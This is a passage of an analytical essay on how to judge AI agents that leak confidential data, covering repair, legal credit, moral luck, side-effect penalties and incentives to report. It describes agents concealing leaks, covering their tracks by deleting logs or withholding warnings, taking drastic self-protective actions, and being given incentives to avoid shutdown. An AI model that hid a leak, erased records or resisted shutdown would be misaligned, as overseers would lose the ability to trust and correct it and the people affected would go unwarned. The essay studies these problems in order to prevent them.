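The difference between the two kinds of key follows from comparing h, the expected hourly harm from leaving a key active, with c, the hourly cost of an outage, as described earlier. If only the agent's current task uses the key, and the agent has already stopped that task, c is close to zero, so revoking the key is right even if misuse is unlikely. For a production key, c could be thousands of dollars an hour, and the agent seldom knows which programs would stop working. To replace the key, the agent would also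 need permission to issue new ones, which it could leak too. The coding agent in the NordLayer case was right to recommend rotation and leave the decision to the engineer.

Waiting for approval can allow more harm, and the risk is greatest when a key is on a public page, where strangers may find it within minutes. A principal can reduce the delay by deciding some cases in advance. For example, it might let the agent revoke any production key that appears on a public page, if it has judged that an outage would do less harm than an exposed key. It can also approve a fixed message asking recipients not to open an attachment until a member of staff contacts them, leaving the agent to decide only when to send it.

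The report to the principal should list each item, the time and tool call that released it, every recipient or sharing setting, and anything the agent has done since. It should separate what the records show from what the agent has inferred, and state what it doesn't know, such as whether anyone has opened the file. It should say where a secret is stored without quoting it, because the report may itself end up in a busy Slack channel. (Whether a prompt report should reduce the blame for the leak is a separate question.)

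A principal also has to specify whose approval counts. The agent that wiped its own mail set-up to protect a secret had asked for confirmation first, but Shapira and colleagues record that the confirmation came from the researcher who wanted the email deleted, not from the agent's owner. A request for approval after a leak should therefore go to a named employee through a channel that outsiders can't use.

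An agent needs less authority to repair its mistakes if its actions don't take effect immediately. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows an agent what each command did and holds the agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

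This can't retrieve anything an agent has already sent, but an email system could hold outgoing messages in the same way. If the company had set a ten-minute delay, the folder would not yet have been sent when the agent wrote its note at 09:02, and the agent would have had eight minutes to cancel the message itself.

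## How the law counts repair when it assesses fault

An agent that cancels a misdirected email before it goes out has prevented the disclosure, so there is no fault to assess. Most repairs come later, when someone outside may already have the file. A good repair may then keep the disclosure from counting as a reportable breach, or reduce the fine. US federal courts also do not accept some repairs as proof of fault, and an organisation that reports its own crime can receive a lower sentence.

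### Whether there is a breach to report

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, presumes that any improper disclosure of health information is a breach unless the hospital shows "a low probability" that the information was compromised. The hospital's risk assessment must cover at least the four factors listed in eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*.

Suppose a hospital asks its agent to send a discharge summary to a patient's family doctor, and the agent emails it to a dental practice with a similar name. The hospital phones the practice ten minutes later.

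The first factor is the nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patient. The summary includes her name, date of birth and hepatitis C diagnosis, so this factor counts against the hospital.

The second is who received the information. The dental practice has its own duty under HIPAA to protect health records, so the risk is lower than with a stranger.

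The third factor is whether anyone "actually acquired or viewed" the information. The practice's mail log shows that nobody had opened the message when the hospital phoned.

The fourth factor is "the extent to which the risk to the protected health information has been mitigated". The practice's manager deletes the message and confirms in writing that no copy remains.

The hospital could probably show a low probability of compromise, and would then not have to notify the patient or the health department. The rule resembles Article 34(3) of the GDPR in that later measures can remove the duty to tell the people affected. It assigns no weights to its factors, however, so a different recipient could change the result. If the agent had sent the summary to the patient's former husband, a promise to delete it would count for much less.

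Speed matters mainly through the third factor. If the hospital had phoned the next day, a receptionist might already have read the summary.

A favourable assessment removes only the duty to notify. HIPAA did not permit the hospital to send the summary to the dental practice, and the deletion doesn't change that.

The definition also excludes inadvertent disclosures within one organisation, but only those by "a person who is authorized to access" the information. If an agent sends a record to the wrong nurse, the hospital might argue that the employee running the agent made the disclosure. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the four factors.

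### A smaller fine for the same violation

Article 83(2) of the GDPR lists what a regulator must consider when deciding whether to fine an organisation and how much. Point (c) covers any action the organisation took "to mitigate the damage suffered by data subjects", meaning the people the data describes.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2022) explain how regulators should apply these factors. According to JD Supra's *EDPB Emphasizes Dissuasive Fines*, the draft told regulators to look particularly at how timely and effective the measures were. Under the guidelines, measures that a company takes voluntarily, before it learns of an investigation, are more likely to reduce the fine than later ones.

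DIGITALEUROPE (2022), a trade association for technology companies, argued in its reply to the draft that spontaneous measures should count whether they come before or after that point. A late repair is better for the people affected than none, but if late measures earned the same credit as early ones, a company could wait to see whether the regulator noticed the leak before spending money on repairs.

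In an early case, the Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. It would have fined the company €525,000, but took off €50,000, or 9.5%, for its efforts to limit the damage, even though these did not shorten the delay. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Booking.com Fined EUR 475,000 for Failure to Timely Notify Dutch Supervisory Authority* (2021), Booking.com had warned customers and advised them how to protect themselves, alerted the hotels involved, posted warnings on its platform and offered to compensate losses.

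### Capita's £14 million

A British decision shows in more detail which repairs reduce a fine. In March 2023, attackers stole data about 6.66 million people from the outsourcing group Capita. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined two of the group's companies under the British version of the GDPR, following its own guidance on fines. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) sets out the calculation, shown here with the two fines added together.

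| Stage | Combined fine |
|---|---|
| Starting point, based on seriousness and turnover | £70.2 million |
| After taking off 20% for mitigating factors | £56.2 million |
| After adding 5% of the parent company's starting point for its greater responsibility | £58.1 million |
| After a cut of about 65% to keep the fines proportionate | £20.3 million |
| After a settlement | £14.0 million |

Capita hired specialists to watch for the stolen data on the dark web, set up a call centre and offered a year of free credit monitoring. The ICO counted these steps as mitigation because they went beyond what it usually expects. It did not count notifying roughly 9,400 people at high risk, which the law required, or restoring the systems and improving security.

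Capita had also reported the breach about 14 hours after the attackers deployed ransomware, within the 72-hour limit. It argued that refusing credit for this would encourage companies to wait until the last moment. The ICO rejected this argument because the law already requires notification without undue delay.

Mitigation accounts for only about a quarter of the total reduction. Without the 20% reduction for mitigation, but with the same percentage cuts afterward, the final penalty would have been about £17.4 million, so mitigation saved Capita roughly £3.4 million. Repair alone saved less than that, because the 20% also reflects Capita's admission of liability and its contact with other authorities.

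The penalty notice treats Capita's security improvements as neutral, but the public announcement, ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), includes them among the mitigating factors the ICO considered after first proposing a £45 million fine. A reader of the announcement could easily conclude that repair explained most of the reduction from £45 million to £14 million.

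The ICO reduced Capita's fine for doing more than the law required, without estimating e, the share of the harm that the response prevented. By May 2024, 269,032 people, about 4% of those affected, had activated the credit monitoring.

Capita also argued that a fine wasn't needed to deter it because it had already fixed the problems. The ICO replied that fines must deter other organisations too. It also thought Capita still had work to do on its security, according to HSF Kramer's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches*.

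### Repairs that a court won't hear about

A company may worry that tightening its security after a leak will look like admitting it was careless before. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence reduces this worry in US federal courts. If a later measure "would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely to occur", the injured person can't use it to prove negligence or other culpable conduct.

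For example, a clinic's agent might email a patient's file to a stranger, and the clinic might then have a staff member approve every outgoing attachment. If the patient sues, she can't use the new approval step to show that the clinic should have had one before the disclosure. She needs other evidence, such as an earlier warning that the clinic ignored.

The drafting committee's notes, reprinted in Justia's *Rule 407*, give two reasons for not letting a later repair be used to prove fault. The first is that a repair isn't an admission, since people also make improvements after pure accidents. The notes quote an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The committee accepted that this reason was not enough by itself, because a later improvement can still be some evidence of earlier carelessness.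 It gave more weight to the second reason, that the law should encourage people to make things safer, or at least not discourage them.

The rule has limits. If the clinic claims that checking attachments would have been impossible, the patient can point out that it now checks them. She can also use a later change to prove who controlled something, if the other side disputes it. The committee cites a case in which a road contractor put up warning signs after an accident, and the court allowed this as evidence that the contractor controlled that stretch of road. Similarly, if a software vendor denied controlling an agent's permissions, evidence that the vendor changed them after the leak could be admissible.

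The rule clearly covers an approval step added after the leak, because that step could have prevented the leak. A court might decide that the rule doesn't cover asking the stranger to delete the file, since that only limits what happens afterwards. The rule applies only to measures taken after the harm, so it doesn't cover a change that the clinic made before the leak.

### Credit for reporting oneself

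The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) contains advisory guidelines for federal judges on fining organisations convicted of crimes. Accidental leaks are rarely crimes, so the guidelines would matter only in unusual cases, such as when a company knowingly used an agent to steal a rival's secrets.

Under §8C2.5, an organisation starts with a culpability score of five points. The judge adds points for aggravating factors, such as obstructing the investigation, and can subtract one, two or five points for candour. The final score determines the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine. The table shows the results for a base fine of $1 million and no other adjustments.

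| What the organisation did | Points off | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the steps below | 0 | 5 | $1 million to $2 million |
| Accepted responsibility | 1 | 4 | $800,000 to $1.6 million |
| Accepted responsibility and cooperated fully | 2 | 3 | $600,000 to $1.2 million |
| Did both and reported the crime itself in time | 5 | 0 | $50,000 to $200,000 |

To earn all five points, the organisation must report the crime "prior to an imminent threat of disclosure or government investigation", and reasonably soon after learning of it. An organisation that cooperates fully but waits until investigators arrive gets only two points. One that denies its guilt at trial and expresses remorse after the verdict normally gets none.

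Repairing the harm does not earn any of these deductions. Under the manual, payments that "merely make victims whole" are also generally no reason to choose a lower fine within the range. Repair counts only indirectly, through a further three-point deduction available to organisations that already had an effective programme to prevent and detect crime. Such a programme must include reasonable steps to remedy any harm. An organisation forfeits this deduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the crime.

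The U.S. Sentencing Commission raised its table of base fines for inflation, effective November 2026. *U.S. Sentencing Commission* (Resch, 2026) lists seven sets of amendments, none of which changes the credit for self-reporting.

### What each rule rewards

The four rules reward different things, so the same response can do well under one and badly under another.

| Rule | What it can change | What it rewards | What may earn nothing |
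|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA's risk assessment | Whether the organisation must notify anyone | Lower risk, often achieved through speed | Effort that leaves the risk high |
| GDPR Article 83(2)(c) | Whether there is a fine, and its size | Prompt, effective and voluntary effort | Steps the law already requires |
| Rule 407 | What evidence of fault a court hears | Nothing directly; it protects those who fix the cause | Steps that only limit later harm |
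| Sentencing guidelines §8C2.5(g) | The range of the fine | Prompt candour | Compensation alone |

Suppose a clinic's agent posts patients' diagnoses online and hundreds of strangers read them. The clinic removes the page, opens a helpline and pays for counselling. Under HIPAA, these efforts would hardly matter, because so many people have already read the diagnoses. The helpline and counselling could still reduce a fine under the GDPR, because they go beyond the clinic's basic duties and may relieve some of the patients' distress.

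The rules also differ on early reporting. Capita got no credit for reporting within hours, while an American company that promptly reports its own crime can reduce its maximum fine by 90%, from $2 million to $200,000 in the example. The difference makes sense because a reward is more useful where reporting is voluntary. Data protection law already required Capita to report, whereas American companies generally have no duty to report their own crimes.

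Under all four rules, the organisation remains responsible for what it did before the repair. Rule 502(b), on privileged documents, is stricter, because a prompt correction counts only if the holder had also taken reasonable care beforehand.

### People, organisations and agents

Lawmakers wrote these rules for people and organisations, which can pay fines and change their behaviour to avoid them. They did not design any of the rules to judge an agent's choice. If an agent's leak leads to a fine, the agent's principal pays it, and the regulator mainly examines the principal's precautions and response.

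The size of a reduction is also a poor guide to how wrong the original action was. The Sentencing Commission says it chose its fine ranges partly to encourage organisations to prevent, detect and report crime. It could increase the credit for self-reporting to get more reports without considering the crimes less serious. Rule 407 likewise excludes evidence that may be relevant to fault, because its drafters wanted people to make things safer.

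HIPAA's four factors don't cover the agent's decision. Suppose one hospital's agent emails a patient's record to the wrong clinic after ignoring an instruction to check the address, and another hospital's agent does the same because a staff member mistyped the address. If both clinics delete the record unread, the two hospitals could reach the same result under HIPAA.

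## How much credit repair should earn when an agent's action is judged

A principal deciding whether to keep using an agent has to distinguish carelessness from being given a wrong address, even though HIPAA may not. A developer deciding what behaviour to train has to do the same. Both also have to decide how much credit to give the agent for a successful repair.

People may disagree about how much credit repair should earn when a leak is easy to repair. For example, an electrician asks a company for its warehouse address, and the company's agent replies with the address and the alarm code. The warehouse manager, who happens to be reading the outgoing mail, changes the code within five minutes, and nobody breaks in.

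### Three ways to judge

A person who judges the agent by residual harm, the harm that remains after every repair, would blame it very little. The best argument for this is that confidentiality matters because of what leaks do to people, and this leak only took five minutes of the manager's time. Judging by residual harm also gives everyone a reason to keep preventing harm, since any harm they prevent improves the verdict.

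Someone else might judge the agent's choice by what it knew, or could have found out, when it sent the message. A repair then counts only if the agent could foresee it and had good reason to think it would be available. The manager's quick reaction earns the agent no credit, because the agent had no idea she was reading the mail. If its instructions had stated that the alarm system issues a new code every hour, it could have counted on that. The argument for this standard is that an agent has to choose before anyone knows the outcome, so a standard that depends on the outcome can't guide it. The drawback is that the verdict is final once the message is sent, so an agent that could still warn the manager gets no credit for doing so.

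An evaluator can also judge the disclosure and the response separately. Here the agent chose badly in sending the code, and the manager, who had different information, responded well by changing it. A single score could give the same mark to an agent that often leaks files but always reports it and one that seldom leaks but hides it. The first needs less access to confidential material, while the second needs someone to check its logs.

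The main objection to giving separate verdicts on the disclosure and the response is that the principal must eventually make one decision, whether to keep the agent, and the method doesn't specify how to weigh a bad disclosure against a good response. This is a gap, but a principal can often avoid the problem by setting the agent's access and its supervision separately.

### Two identical leaks

Two clinics use the same agent, and in each clinic it emails a patient's psychiatric report to an address with one wrong letter. One address belongs to an abandoned account, which the mail provider later deletes with the report unread. The other belongs to the patient's neighbour, who reads the report and tells people about it.

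Most people would judge the agent whose email reached the neighbour more harshly, although both agents made the same choice on the same information and neither controlled who owned the address. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), moral luck occurs when someone can correctly be judged morally even though a significant part of what she is judged for depends on factors beyond her control. This is puzzling because most people also accept that people are morally responsible only for what they control, which a textbook chapter, *Responsibility and Moral Luck*, calls the control principle.

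The modern debate about moral luck began with a pair of papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. In a standard example from discussions of Nagel's *Moral luck* (1976), two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in his path. If the control principle is right, and people are to blame only for what they can control, the two drivers are equally to blame. Yet hardly anyone would react to them in the same way.

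If we judge an agent by the harm that remains, luck affects the verdict, and the agent whose email went unread did almost nothing wrong. If we judge the choice, we treat the two agents alike. This is close to what Williams called the Kantian conception. A later book chapter, also titled *Moral luck*, describes it as the view that others should judge a person by her intentions and the care she took. If we give two verdicts, the disclosures are equally bad, but the clinic whose report reached the neighbour must do much more in response.

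Outcomes are useful for judging people because an accident may be the best available evidence of how careful someone was. They are less useful for judging AI agents, because a developer can run the same agent on the same task a thousand times with invented records and count how often it gets the address wrong. If it does so in 3% of runs, its error rate is 3% at both clinics, whoever received the emails.

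Luck also evens out over many cases. Suppose one misdirected report in ten reaches an abandoned account and does no harm, while each of the others does 100 units. The average is 90 units, so judging a thousand leaks by their outcomes gives about the same total as judging them by expected harm. But a principal usually judges only one or two incidents, and judging those by outcome may mean keeping a careless agent because nobody read the file.

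Williams's best-known example is a fictionalised version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art without knowing whether he will succeed. Williams thought only success could justify the choice, if anything could. An agent might take a similar gamble by sending a customer's medical history to an ambulance service because her messages suggest that she has collapsed. The disclosure may save her life if she has, but if she has only fallen asleep, the agent has exposed her history for nothing. The outcome is a poor basis for judging the agent, because the principal needs a rule for the next ambiguous message, and the agent will have to apply it before knowing the outcome.

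Williams also discussed a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander wouldn't, and he may want to make amends. Similarly, the clinic whose report reached the neighbour should help the patient even if it took every reasonable precaution. A duty to repair can therefore exist without fault in the disclosure, which is another reason to judge the response separately.

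### Whether it matters who did the repairing

The warehouse could have escaped a burglary in several ways. The agent might have noticed its mistake and asked the manager to change the code. The manager might have caught the mistake herself, as she did. Or the electrician might have lost his phone before reading the message. Nobody breaks in in any of these cases, so the residual harm is almost the same. A person who looks only at residual harm therefore has no reason to distinguish between them.

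When the principal does the repairing, judging an agent by residual harm partly measures the principal's own staff. Suppose two companies use the same agent and it leaks the same password at both. One company's security team changes the password within minutes, and the other's takes a week. The agent would look much safer at the first company, although it behaved identically at both.

The principal's ability to repair the damage can still matter when judging the agent's original choice. If the agent knew that the security team worked around the clock, it took a smaller risk. But it was also relying on other people's work without asking them, and a principal may reasonably object to that even when the repair succeeds.

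The simplest rule for judging the response is to credit each party with the harm that its own action prevented. In the leak to the supplier, the agent would have earned credit for preventing 13 units of harm if it had immediately alerted an employee. It earned nothing for its unread log entry. Under this rule, nobody gets credit for a lost phone or an abandoned mailbox.

The rule needs limits. An agent that prevents harm by exceeding its authority, such as by shutting down a mail server, has made a new bad choice that should be judged separately. Preventing the harm may also require two parties, as when an agent raises the alarm and only the manager can change the code. Subtracting each one's contribution in turn would then count the same prevented harm twice, so they have to share the credit.

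### When undoing an effect defeats the task

To credit someone with preventing harm, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers who study side effects, the unwanted changes an AI agent makes while pursuing a goal, have found that the choice of comparison can make an agent behave strangely. In much of their work, they use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, and test the agents in small simulated grids.

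Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is the state the agent is compared with, and β sets how much deviation from it matters. Relative reachability measures deviation by how much less able the agent is to reach each possible state than it would be from the baseline, averaged over all states. If there are 100 states, all reachable from the baseline, and the agent can now never reach 20 of them, the deviation is 0.2. This measure penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one. A simpler measure, which only checks whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

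An obvious baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In one test, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. With this baseline and several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation, and letting it break reduced the penalty. The researchers call it offsetting when an agent cancels an effect it caused earlier.

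*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a different baseline, in which the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so putting it back brings no benefit. In the 2018 tests, agents using this stepwise baseline avoided offsetting under every version of the penalty.

Turner and his coauthors also measured deviation differently, by what they call attainable utility. They gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and calculated how well it could achieve each one:

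penalty = sum over the goals of |value attainable after acting − value attainable after doing nothing|

The aim is to keep options open in case the designers have specified the wrong goal and need to correct it. A correction made after a robot has broken expensive equipment comes too late. Similarly, retraining an agent after a leak doesn't make the disclosed information confidential again. In the researchers' tests, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects.

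The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for some repairs that people want. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. An agent that predicts this is penalized when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline already includes the broken vase and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start.

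An agent with access to confidential information should undo some of its actions and leave others in place. If it opens a shared folder so that an auditor can collect one file, it should close the folder afterwards. If a clinic asks it to publish new opening hours, it shouldn't take the page down after reporting success. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes a similar distinction. Undoing is desirable when it reverses something the agent did as a means to the task, such as opening a door, and undesirable when it reverses a consequence of completing the task, such as a vase being intact.

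One of the two baselines compares the actual world with one in which the agent never acted. This is like judging a leak by residual harm, because the penalty shrinks as repair brings the actual world closer to the other one. The stepwise baseline with a forecast is like judging the choice to send the file on the assumption that nobody will repair anything. It penalizes the agent in full for sending the file and gives it no reason to repair the damage afterward.

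Lindner and his coauthors describe offsetting as what happens when an agent "covers up its tracks", and after a leak an agent could do this literally. If the agent had never acted, there would be no log of a disclosure and no worried customer. An agent that tried only to restore that world might delete the log and would have a reason not to warn the customer, since the log and the warning are both further changes. The distinction between means and consequences doesn't help here, because the record of a leak is neither. A principal who rewards undoing should therefore state that the reward doesn't cover deleting logs or withholding notices.

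### Later work on reversibility

Nobody has yet found a baseline that permits all the wanted undoing and none of the unwanted. Krakovna and her colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose the reward if it put the vase back. Lindner and his coauthors object that a high enough reward could lead the agent to ignore side effects of the finished state, that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent which keeps earning rewards has a reason to avoid being shut down. An agent that answers email all day, for example, has a task with no clear end.

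Undoing an action can also cause harm. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, points out that people may have based decisions on a change long before the agent reverses it. If an agent accidentally publishes a draft price list, withdrawing it after an hour affects few people, but withdrawing it after a month could disrupt customers who have planned their budgets around it.

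Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this by comparing three ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file, including cases where somebody else had since changed the file. Restoring a complete saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's later work. Merging the versions preserved that work if it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping changes unresolved.

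Their main contribution is a scale that ranks an agent's tool calls by how far people can reverse them, from R0, which includes reading a file, to R4, the hardest to undo. People can restore the earlier state exactly only if they have a full record of it and permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message, and an organisation can't give it a lower class in its own settings.

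R4 is the right class for a disclosure if the question is whether it can be undone, since the recipient may have read it. But R4 includes both a leaked API key, which the company can revoke, and a leaked diagnosis, which it can do little about. A principal deciding which messages need approval therefore needs to know both the class and e, the share of the harm that a response would prevent.

Ratings on the scale also show how hard it is to judge reversibility in advance. One of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI model. His rating matched the existing one in only 75 cases, and in 67 others he chose a higher class. The disagreements were partly about whether outsiders might observe a change and who could reverse it. An agent deciding mid-task whether someone could repair a leak faces the same uncertainties, with less time to consider them.

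*POLAR* (2026) describes a system that plans recovery steps before the agent acts, so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. The plan would be useful evidence when judging the agent's choice. If it included a step to revoke the key, repair was foreseeable. If the system found no way to recover the file and the agent sent it anyway, the agent should get no credit if the file is later recovered by luck.

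*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which its operator can always roll back, from its changes to the outside world, which are only partly reversible. After a leak, the operator can erase the file from the agent's working memory, but the recipient still has it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility by adjusting the strength of the penalty as the agent works, which gives guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A low long-run rate is valuable, but it doesn't help someone whose diagnosis was in a file that leaked.

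### Judging the leak to the supplier

Judging the agent's choice in the supplier example requires estimating what it could have expected when it sent the folder at 09:00. It might have known that anyone who noticed the mistake would respond, but it couldn't have known that anyone would notice. If there was a 50% chance that the company would notice at 13:00 and a 50% chance that it would never notice, the expected harm for each item is halfway between the harm without repair and the residual harm.

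| Item | Harm without repair | Residual harm | Expected harm at 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |
| Product plan | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Diagnosis | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Total | 220 | 91 | 155.5 |

The agent is responsible for 91 units if it is judged by residual harm, and the key contributes very little to that total. Judging the agent by its choice instead raises the figure to 155.5 units of risk, about a third of which comes from the key. The two methods give results that differ by 47.5 units for the key but by only 2 for the diagnosis. The amount of credit given for repair therefore matters mostly for secrets that can be replaced, since little can be repaired when a fact stays known.

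The agent's choice was bad on either figure, because it could have attached only the meeting notes with almost no extra effort. It might not have known that the folder contained a diagnosis, but it could have checked the folder before attaching it.

If we judge the disclosure separately from the responses to it, the disclosure is bad for the reason just given. The agent responded poorly, because it recognised the problem within two minutes and told nobody. The company responded well by acting as soon as an employee noticed, although it might be at fault for giving the agent access to the folder.

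Relative reachability and attainable utility suggest another test, based on which choices somebody had before the leak and still can't get back after every repair. Krakovna and her colleagues argued in 2020 that side effects matter because they may make impossible something people later want to do. By this test, the company loses almost nothing from the leak of the key, since it can issue a new one and carry on as before. The leak of the plan causes a moderate loss, because the company can still choose its launch date and price but can no longer decide when people at the supplier first learn about the design.

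The company can no longer keep its customer's diagnosis confidential. The customer has lost more, because she can no longer decide whether the people who read the request learn about her illness, or whether they hear it from her first. The test has to cover everyone the leak affects, because she isn't the agent's principal and a test that covered only the principal's choices would miss the most serious loss here.

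For the same reason, attainable utility would not work for leaks without changes. Naiff and Goel note that such measures count what the agent itself can achieve. Sending a stranger's diagnosis to a supplier barely changes what the agent can do next, so the penalty could be close to zero.

Unlike the residual harm formula, asking about lost choices doesn't require an estimate of the harm that would have followed without a response, which the people who carried out the response have a reason to exaggerate. But a simple count treats all choices the same, even though some matter far more than others. In 2018 Krakovna and her colleagues suggested giving different weights to different states, but somebody still has to choose the weights. The test also overlooks harm that removes no choices, such as a small bill that a thief ran up with the key.

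### When repair makes carelessness look cheap

Residual harm, as defined here, excludes the burden of the repair. That omission can reverse a judgement about whether the agent should have been more careful.

Suppose a company's agent sends out a batch of contracts each week. Checking the attachments costs 2 units and prevents any leak. Without the check, there is a 0.1 probability of a leak that would do 100 units of harm. Repair removes 90 of those units but costs other people 30, because customers have to change passwords and recipients have to search their mailboxes. The expected cost of skipping the check is:

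without any repair: 0.1 × 100 = 10

with repair, ignoring its cost: 0.1 × (100 − 90) = 1

with repair, counting its cost: 0.1 × (100 − 90 + 30) = 4

If the company ignores the cost of repair, carelessness costs 1 unit and care costs 2, so carelessness looks better. When the company counts the cost of repair, carelessness costs twice as much as care. The answer changes once the repair costs others more than 10 units.

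Repairing a leak is still right once it has happened, since the repair removes 90 units of harm and imposes a burden of 30, but planning to rely on repair is a mistake. An agent that skips the check and then cleans up very well deserves a bad verdict for skipping the check and a good one for the clean-up. A single figure for residual harm would hide the bad decision.

The calculation assumes that the repair always works and that the check catches every leak. If the repair sometimes fails completely, carelessness costs more than care once the failure rate exceeds about one in nine, even if the company ignores the 30 units, because 0.1 × (10 + 90/9) = 2. If the check only halves the chance of a leak, the total cost is 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 4 units, the same as with no check, so a weak check may not be worthwhile.

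The most important thing the figures omit is who bears each burden. The company does the work of checking, while the repair falls on its customers and the recipients, who never agreed to this. Adding the two together treats a stranger's time as equal to the company's. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't burden outsiders to save itself work would object to skipping the check even if the totals favoured it.

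### Whether credit makes leaking cheap

One objection to giving any credit for repair is that an agent, or the company running it, has less reason to be careful if it knows that a good clean-up will earn forgiveness. The usual reply is that giving no credit encourages concealment, since an agent that faces the full penalty even if it repairs the damage may hide the leak and hope that nobody finds out.

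A numerical example can test both points. "Penalty" here means a lower score in training or the loss of permissions, since an agent can't pay a fine. Suppose a leak does 100 units of harm, and an agent that hides it has a 0.5 chance of being discovered and receiving a penalty of 100. If the agent reports the leak, others can repair 90 units of the harm, and the principal deducts a share k of those 90 units from the agent's penalty.

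expected penalty for hiding: 0.5 × 100 = 50

penalty for reporting: 100 − k × 90

Reporting the leak gives the agent a lower penalty than hiding it only if 100 − 90k is less than 50, so k must exceed 50/90, or about 56%. With no credit, an agent that cared only about its penalty would hide the leak.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) analyses when people who break the law will report themselves. Someone who cares only about the expected sanction will report a harmful act if the sanction for reporting is no higher than the sanction for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. The paper shows that if an authority sets the two equal, people will report their harmful acts but be no more or less willing to commit them, because the expected sanction is unchanged.

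This largely answers the objection. In the example, an agent that intends to hide any leak already expects a penalty of 50, so a credit that lowers the penalty for a reported leak to just under 50 barely weakens the deterrent. Kaplow and Shavell found that such a scheme also saves the authority the cost of investigating people who report themselves. Reporting a leak early also allows someone to repair the damage, a benefit their basic model doesn't include.

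More generous credit does give the agent less reason to be careful. With full credit, the penalty for a reported leak is only 10 units. If the chance of a leak is again 0.1 and the effort of checking counts as 2 units, the expected penalty for carelessness is 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit, so the agent will skip the check. It will prefer care only if the penalty for a reported leak is more than 20 units, so k must be below 80/90, or about 89%. Any credit between 56% and 89% therefore encourages both care and reporting in this example.

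The principal might also want to penalise the agent for the 30 units that other people lose because of the repair. This discourages carelessness, but it also discourages reporting, so the credit needed to encourage reporting rises from 56% to 89%. The agent's incentives depend on the total penalty for a reported leak, which has to stay between 20 and 50 however the principal divides it up.

The credit should also never exceed the harm repaired. Otherwise, an agent could gain by causing a leak and then cleaning it up. Turner and his coauthors similarly write that an agent should have no incentive to build a car and then immediately take it apart.

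The figures so far are for a leak that responders can mostly repair. The table shows how the credit needed depends on the chance of discovery. It also includes a leak like the diagnosis, for which repair removes only 10 of the 100 units.

| Chance that someone discovers a hidden leak | Credit needed if repair removes 90 units | Credit needed if repair removes 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83% | Impossible |
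| 0.5 | 56% | Impossible |
| 0.75 | 28% | Impossible |
| 0.9 | 11% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 6% | 50% |

"Impossible" means that even with full credit for repair, the agent would be better off hiding the leak than reporting it. Credit for repair is therefore a poor way to encourage honesty about leaks that do lasting harm, because the agent can repair too little of the harm to earn enough credit. The customer would still want to know about such a leak, so the principal must give the agent another reason to report it.

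One solution is to penalise concealment separately. If the penalty for a discovered leak is 100 units for the disclosure and another 110 for concealing it, and hidden leaks are discovered half the time, an agent that hides the leak expects to lose 0.5 × 210 = 105 units. An agent that reports it loses at most 100, even with no credit for repair. The principal can then encourage reporting without reducing the penalty for the leak itself. This is easiest to arrange with separate verdicts on the disclosure and the response, since concealment is part of the response and doesn't change how bad the disclosure was.

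All these calculations assume that the agent knows its chance of being caught and that the chance is the same for every leak. In practice an agent may learn more about its chance after the leak. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, study offenders who learn about their own risk of capture after committing the crime and then decide whether to come forward. An agent that has emailed a file to an abandoned account may reasonably conclude that nobody will complain. A credit designed for an average chance of 0.5 won't persuade it to report that leak.

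Agents may also fail to report leaks for reasons unrelated to penalties. Some don't notice their mistakes, and many don't mention gaps in their work even when no penalty is threatened. A heavier penalty for concealment could even teach an agent in training to hide leaks more skilfully, if the developer penalises only the concealment it detects.

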